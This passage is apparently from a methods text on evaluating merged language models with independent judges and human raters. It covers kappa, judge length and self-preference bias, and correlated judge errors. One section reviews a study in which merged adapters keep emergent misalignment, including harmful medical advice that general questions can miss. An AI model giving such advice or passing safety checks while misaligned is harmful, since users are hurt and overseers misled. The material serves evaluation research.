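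Yu and Choi compared their method with TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP, which averages models along a curve instead of a straight line. But they ran those baselines on different hardware, where the unmerged checkpoints scored about 0.3 points higher. To correct for this, they compared each merge with checkpoints scored on the same hardware. By this comparison, all three baselines did worse than the checkpoints, but none had gone through the same series of shortlists and penalty factors as their method.

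The experiment gives weak evidence that averaging checkpoints helps slightly, and almost none that weighting them by loss improves alignment. To test the weighting, Yu and Choi could have drawn random sets of weights for the same checkpoints, one set for each penalty factor they tried. They could then have picked the best random set and the best penalty factor on one set of questions, and compared the two on another.

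## Having the chosen merge scored by an external evaluator

Fresh prompts, repeated runs and well-tuned baselines all make a gain on the keyword rule more believable, but they don't show whether the merge also improved on the target, because the rule has the same kinds of scoring errors on new prompts. To check that, the experimenter needs an external evaluator with different errors.

### Degrees of independence

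No evaluator is completely independent of the selection score, but some share far fewer of its mistakes than others.

| Evaluator | What it adds | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another rule | Other phrasings of a refusal | Looks only at wording, so it can pass the same apologetic but compliant replies |
| Model judge from another family | The content of the whole answer | Shares biases with other model judges |
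| Reward model | A score learned from human preferences | May have the same training data as one of the fine-tunes |
| Blinded human raters | People's judgement, without knowing which merge produced the answer | See only the experimenter's prompts and rubric |
| Outside group | Its own prompts and rubric, and no stake in the result | May have a different target in mind |

The order is rough. For example, a reward model trained on the same preference data as the safety fine-tune is less independent than a judge from another developer.

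Replacing a rule with a model judge usually gives the biggest improvement for the least effort. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of over seven million replies, used two judges from different model families, in case one family's safety training skewed the labels. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) used a judge from a second family to check both its labels and its conclusion. It compared refusals across 44 pairs of social identities, and the second judge's labels showed the same direction of unfairness in 42 of them.

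An evaluator is no longer independent once its scores influence the choice of merge. If the experimenter shows a human panel the five best merges and publishes the panel's favourite, the panel has done the last round of selection. The winner then needs to be scored by a different evaluator, or at least by the same panel on new prompts, with a note that the panel helped choose it.

### A blinded comparison

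1. Freeze the chosen merge, then generate answers from it and from the default merge to the same fresh prompts, with the same settings.
2. Include benign prompts as well as harmful ones, and keep the two sets of results separate.
3. Write the rubric before anyone reads the answers.
4. Replace the model names with random codes and shuffle all the answers together.
5. Have each evaluator label every answer, or the same random sample of prompts for both merges.
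6. Report the gain under each evaluator, with a paired interval, and the evaluators' agreement on each merge's answers.

Evaluators can label refusals one answer at a time. Helpfulness is often easier to judge by comparing two answers side by side, but then their order matters. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Random inconsistency alone can't explain a rate that high, so the judges were partly choosing by position. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p, independently each time, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

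Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. This removes the advantage of going first, though it throws away some real preferences. Their five judges, mostly newer models, gave consistent verdicts on 79% to 89% of comparisons.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two evaluators can agree often without either being much good. If human raters count 71% of a merge's replies as refusals, a rule that passes every reply will agree with them 71% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

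κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the evaluators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they pass answers at rates u and v, then p_e = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v). For the rule that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 71%, so κ is zero.

In the running example, blinded human raters now label both merges' answers to the 400 fresh prompts. They pass an answer if it actually declines the harmful request.

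| Replies | Chosen merge | Default merge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and raters both pass | 268 | 272 |
| Only the rule passes | 24 | 12 |
| Only the raters pass | 12 | 12 |
| Neither passes | 96 | 104 |
| **Keyword score** | **73%** | **71%** |
| **Human score** | **70%** | **71%** |

The rule and the raters agree on 740 of the 800 answers, or 92.5%. Chance agreement is 59%, so κ is 0.82, which most researchers would consider good. Yet the chosen merge leads the default by 2 points according to the rule and trails it by 1 according to the raters. The rule wrongly passes 24 of the chosen merge's replies and only 12 of the default's, and those 12 extra mistakes raise the chosen merge's score by 3 points relative to the default's.

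Calculated separately, κ is 0.78 for the chosen merge and 0.85 for the default. The difference is a useful warning, but either figure would look reassuring by itself, so the experimenter has to report the gain under each evaluator as well as the agreement between evaluators.

The original 5-point gain is now the sum of a target gain of −1 point, a proxy-target gap of 3 points, and 3 points that disappeared on fresh prompts. These are estimates, and if the raters' verdicts on the two merges differ on 56 prompts, the paired interval for the target gain runs from −4.7 to 2.7 points, so the chosen merge could still be slightly better than the default. But the proxy gain did not appear in the human labels, and the experimenter has no good reason to prefer the chosen merge.

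### When errors differ between the merges

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the general form of this problem. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of truly good answers that the evaluator passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The measured pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both merges, the second merge's score cancels the constant part of the first's, and

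measured gain = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true gain

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a useless one. As long as J is positive, the measured gain is too small but has the right sign. Neither is guaranteed when q₁ or q₀ differs between the merges. In the running example, the rule passes 96% of true refusals from either merge, but it correctly fails 80% of the chosen merge's other replies and 90% of the default's.

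*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses the bias by estimating q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have also labelled. Solving the equation above for θ then gives a corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Labeling answers from only one model and using the same correction for both can make the comparison less accurate. In the running example, applying the default merge's error rates to both merges increases the 2-point gain to 2.3 points. With each merge's own error rates, the formula gives 70% and 71%, the same as the raters' scores.

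Fiedler found a much larger failure on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two model judges from different developers scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with intervals that excluded zero. Applying one shared correction to both models increased these apparent deficits to 33 and 22 points. A method that used human labels for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14 to 15 points. The judges were unusually bad here, with a J of only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, so most comparisons won't go this wrong. But because the two judges agreed, checking one against the other would have made an experimenter more confident in the wrong winner.

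It also matters which comparisons a judge gets wrong. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people equally often, and found that they ranked the models much worse when their errors fell on pairs with a clear winner than when they fell on close pairs. A judge with a good record of ranking very different models may therefore be little help in choosing between two neighbouring merges, which are a close pair.

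### Biases that model judges share

A second model judge is most useful if its mistakes differ from those of the selection score. Length bias is common in model judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of the four judges it compared. In a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, covered in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's judgement 36.6% of the time. Google's guidance on auditing model judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, also lists length, along with order, formatting and a preference for related models.

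Length bias matters for merges because changing the coefficients can easily change the length of the answers. If the experimenter chose the merge by average answer length, a judge that favours long answers could confirm the gain just because the answers are longer. Reporting each merge's average answer length next to the judge's scores takes almost no work and makes this easier to spot.

Many judges also favour answers from their own model family. A judge that often picks its own family's answers may simply belong to a strong family, so Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared judges. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Familiarity may partly explain this, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*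 (2026), eight models ranked medical answers without knowing who wrote them, and they placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Arena, which runs a leaderboard based on human votes, reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

The size of this bias is disputed, and some judges don't have it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family bias in Llama or Mistral judges, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in any of the three families it tested. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the measured effect comes from questions the judge can't answer correctly itself, where its verdicts are unreliable whoever wrote the answers. In Han and Kim's study, three judges favoured their own provider's systems, one rated its own provider's systems lower than human voters did, and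 one showed no clear preference for its own provider's but strongly favoured a competitor's.

A judge's preference for the base model's family should largely cancel out when it compares two merges of the same fine-tunes. But the judge may still favour one merge if a fine-tune was trained on another model's output. For example, if the safety fine-tune was trained on refusals generated by a GPT model, a GPT judge might favour whichever merge contains more of that fine-tune. The experimenter should check the source of each fine-tune's training data before picking a judge.

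Using more judges helps less than you might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between judges' errors and converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate on a general benchmark, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was only 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right 68% of the time. So choosing judges from different developers didn't make their errors independent. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, though, and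 a hard question can mislead independent judges too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) raises the same caution about the 50 items on which all 32 of its judges disagreed with the human label.

Han and Kim tested whether adding a second judge makes a conclusion more reliable. Their judges compared answers from nine chatbots on 4,000 prompts, each with a human vote. The correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. On the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human favourite, two of the low-cost judges each picked the right winner 22 times, and both got the same pair wrong. A third reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and got only seven right. Requiring this weak judge to agree with one of the better ones removed most of its errors, but left a verdict on only eight of the 23 pairs. A second judge can expose a bad one, but it adds little when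 both are good. Without human labels, the experimenter can't tell which situation applies.

### How far human raters agree

Human raters don't always agree either, and the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the question. In the study of refusals and humour, one expert labelled 1,540 replies as refusals or not, and agreed with both model judges at a κ above 0.89. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, three reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a model judge's safety labels. Awuni and colleagues asked the broader question of which of two answers was better. Two graduate-level researchers gave the same verdict on 66.5% of 400 blinded pairs (κ = 0.48), even after the team had excluded a third annotator under quality rules set in advance.

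Model judges also agree more on specific features of a reply than on its overall quality. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused (κ about 0.98) and fairly well on whether it had added a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80), but agreed so little on quality that the paper dropped that measure. Asking whether a reply contains usable instructions is therefore likely to give more consistent labels than asking whether it is a good reply, but it captures less of what the experimenter wants to measure. The experimenter can ask both questions and report the results separately.

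At least two people should label a shared part of the sample without seeing each other's labels or the model judge's. Their agreement shows how much to expect from any other evaluator. If two raters reach a κ of only 0.5, a model judge that reaches 0.5 with one of them may be about as good as a second person. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds that no single statistic is enough when raters give grades. A judge that is always two grades too strict can correlate perfectly with people while failing answers that they would pass.

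### Two merging studies

Zhou and Rodolà (2026) give a good example of checking a model judge in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They studied behaviours that a model picks up during fine-tuning without being trained for them. Some of their models had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and had also become misaligned on unrelated questions. They merged LoRA adapters and had a model judge score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below an alignment threshold.

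When Zhou and Rodolà merged two misaligned adapters, the merge kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight they tested. When they merged one with an equal share of a benign adapter, almost none of the broad misalignment remained. The broad misalignment also fell faster than the narrow bad advice. With a 40% share of the benign adapter, one medical merge kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. Someone who tested that merge only with general questions might conclude it was nearly safe, and a more independent evaluator reading the same answers wouldn't correct the mistake.

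Merging may also fail to create an ability. In a different set of adapters, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, one trained on two tasks together recovered a hidden word 23.7% of the time. Merges of two adapters trained on the tasks separately reached at most 12.6%.

The misalignment results depend on the model judge, so Zhou and Rodolà gave a blinded sample of 621 answers to a second judge from a different developer, with the same rubric. The two judges agreed at κ = 0.79 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.84). Because two language models can share a bias, they also had one person label 62 answers. That person agreed with the first judge on 90% of them (κ = 0.80). This implies a chance agreement of about 50%, so the sample probably had similar numbers of aligned and misaligned answers, which makes it a reasonable test.

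Zhou and Rodolà acknowledge that one person's ratings are weaker evidence than a panel's. With 62 answers, there were about six disagreements, too few to show whether the judge makes more mistakes at some mixing weights than at others. They also tested only adapters, not merges of full models, and had to write their own finance questions, so they advise readers to treat the medical results as the main evidence. For the medical merge, though, the difference between 10% and 37% is far larger than the 2-point gain in the running example, and only a large change in the judge's error rates would reverse it. When they recalculated the results with six different pairs of thresholds, the broad misalignment never faded significantly more slowly than the narrow behaviour. Because they report the whole range of mixing weights instead of a single winner, selection optimism isn't a concern.

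In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) trained a Polish language model with three methods of learning from human preferences, merged the results in pairs, and used a single judge, Llama-3.1-70B, to compare each answer with one written by a person. The judge scored seven qualities, including safety, conciseness, proactivity and wrongly refusing a request, on 181 prompts. The study's strengths are that it covers both safe and unsafe prompts, repeats the training three times, and uses a judge from a different family than the merged models, which descend from a Mistral model. But the paper reports no check of the judge against people or a second model.

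Motyka and colleagues found little change in safety, and concluded that two of their merges were better overall than their best parent models, mainly because they were more proactive. Compared with the average of its two parents, one merge gained 12.6 points on proactivity and lost 3.1 on conciseness, and the other gained 8.0 and lost 3.5. The answers may have become more helpful, or they may only have become longer, with the judge scoring longer answers as more proactive. It would help to have Polish speakers label a few hundred of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and to compare the models' average answer lengths.
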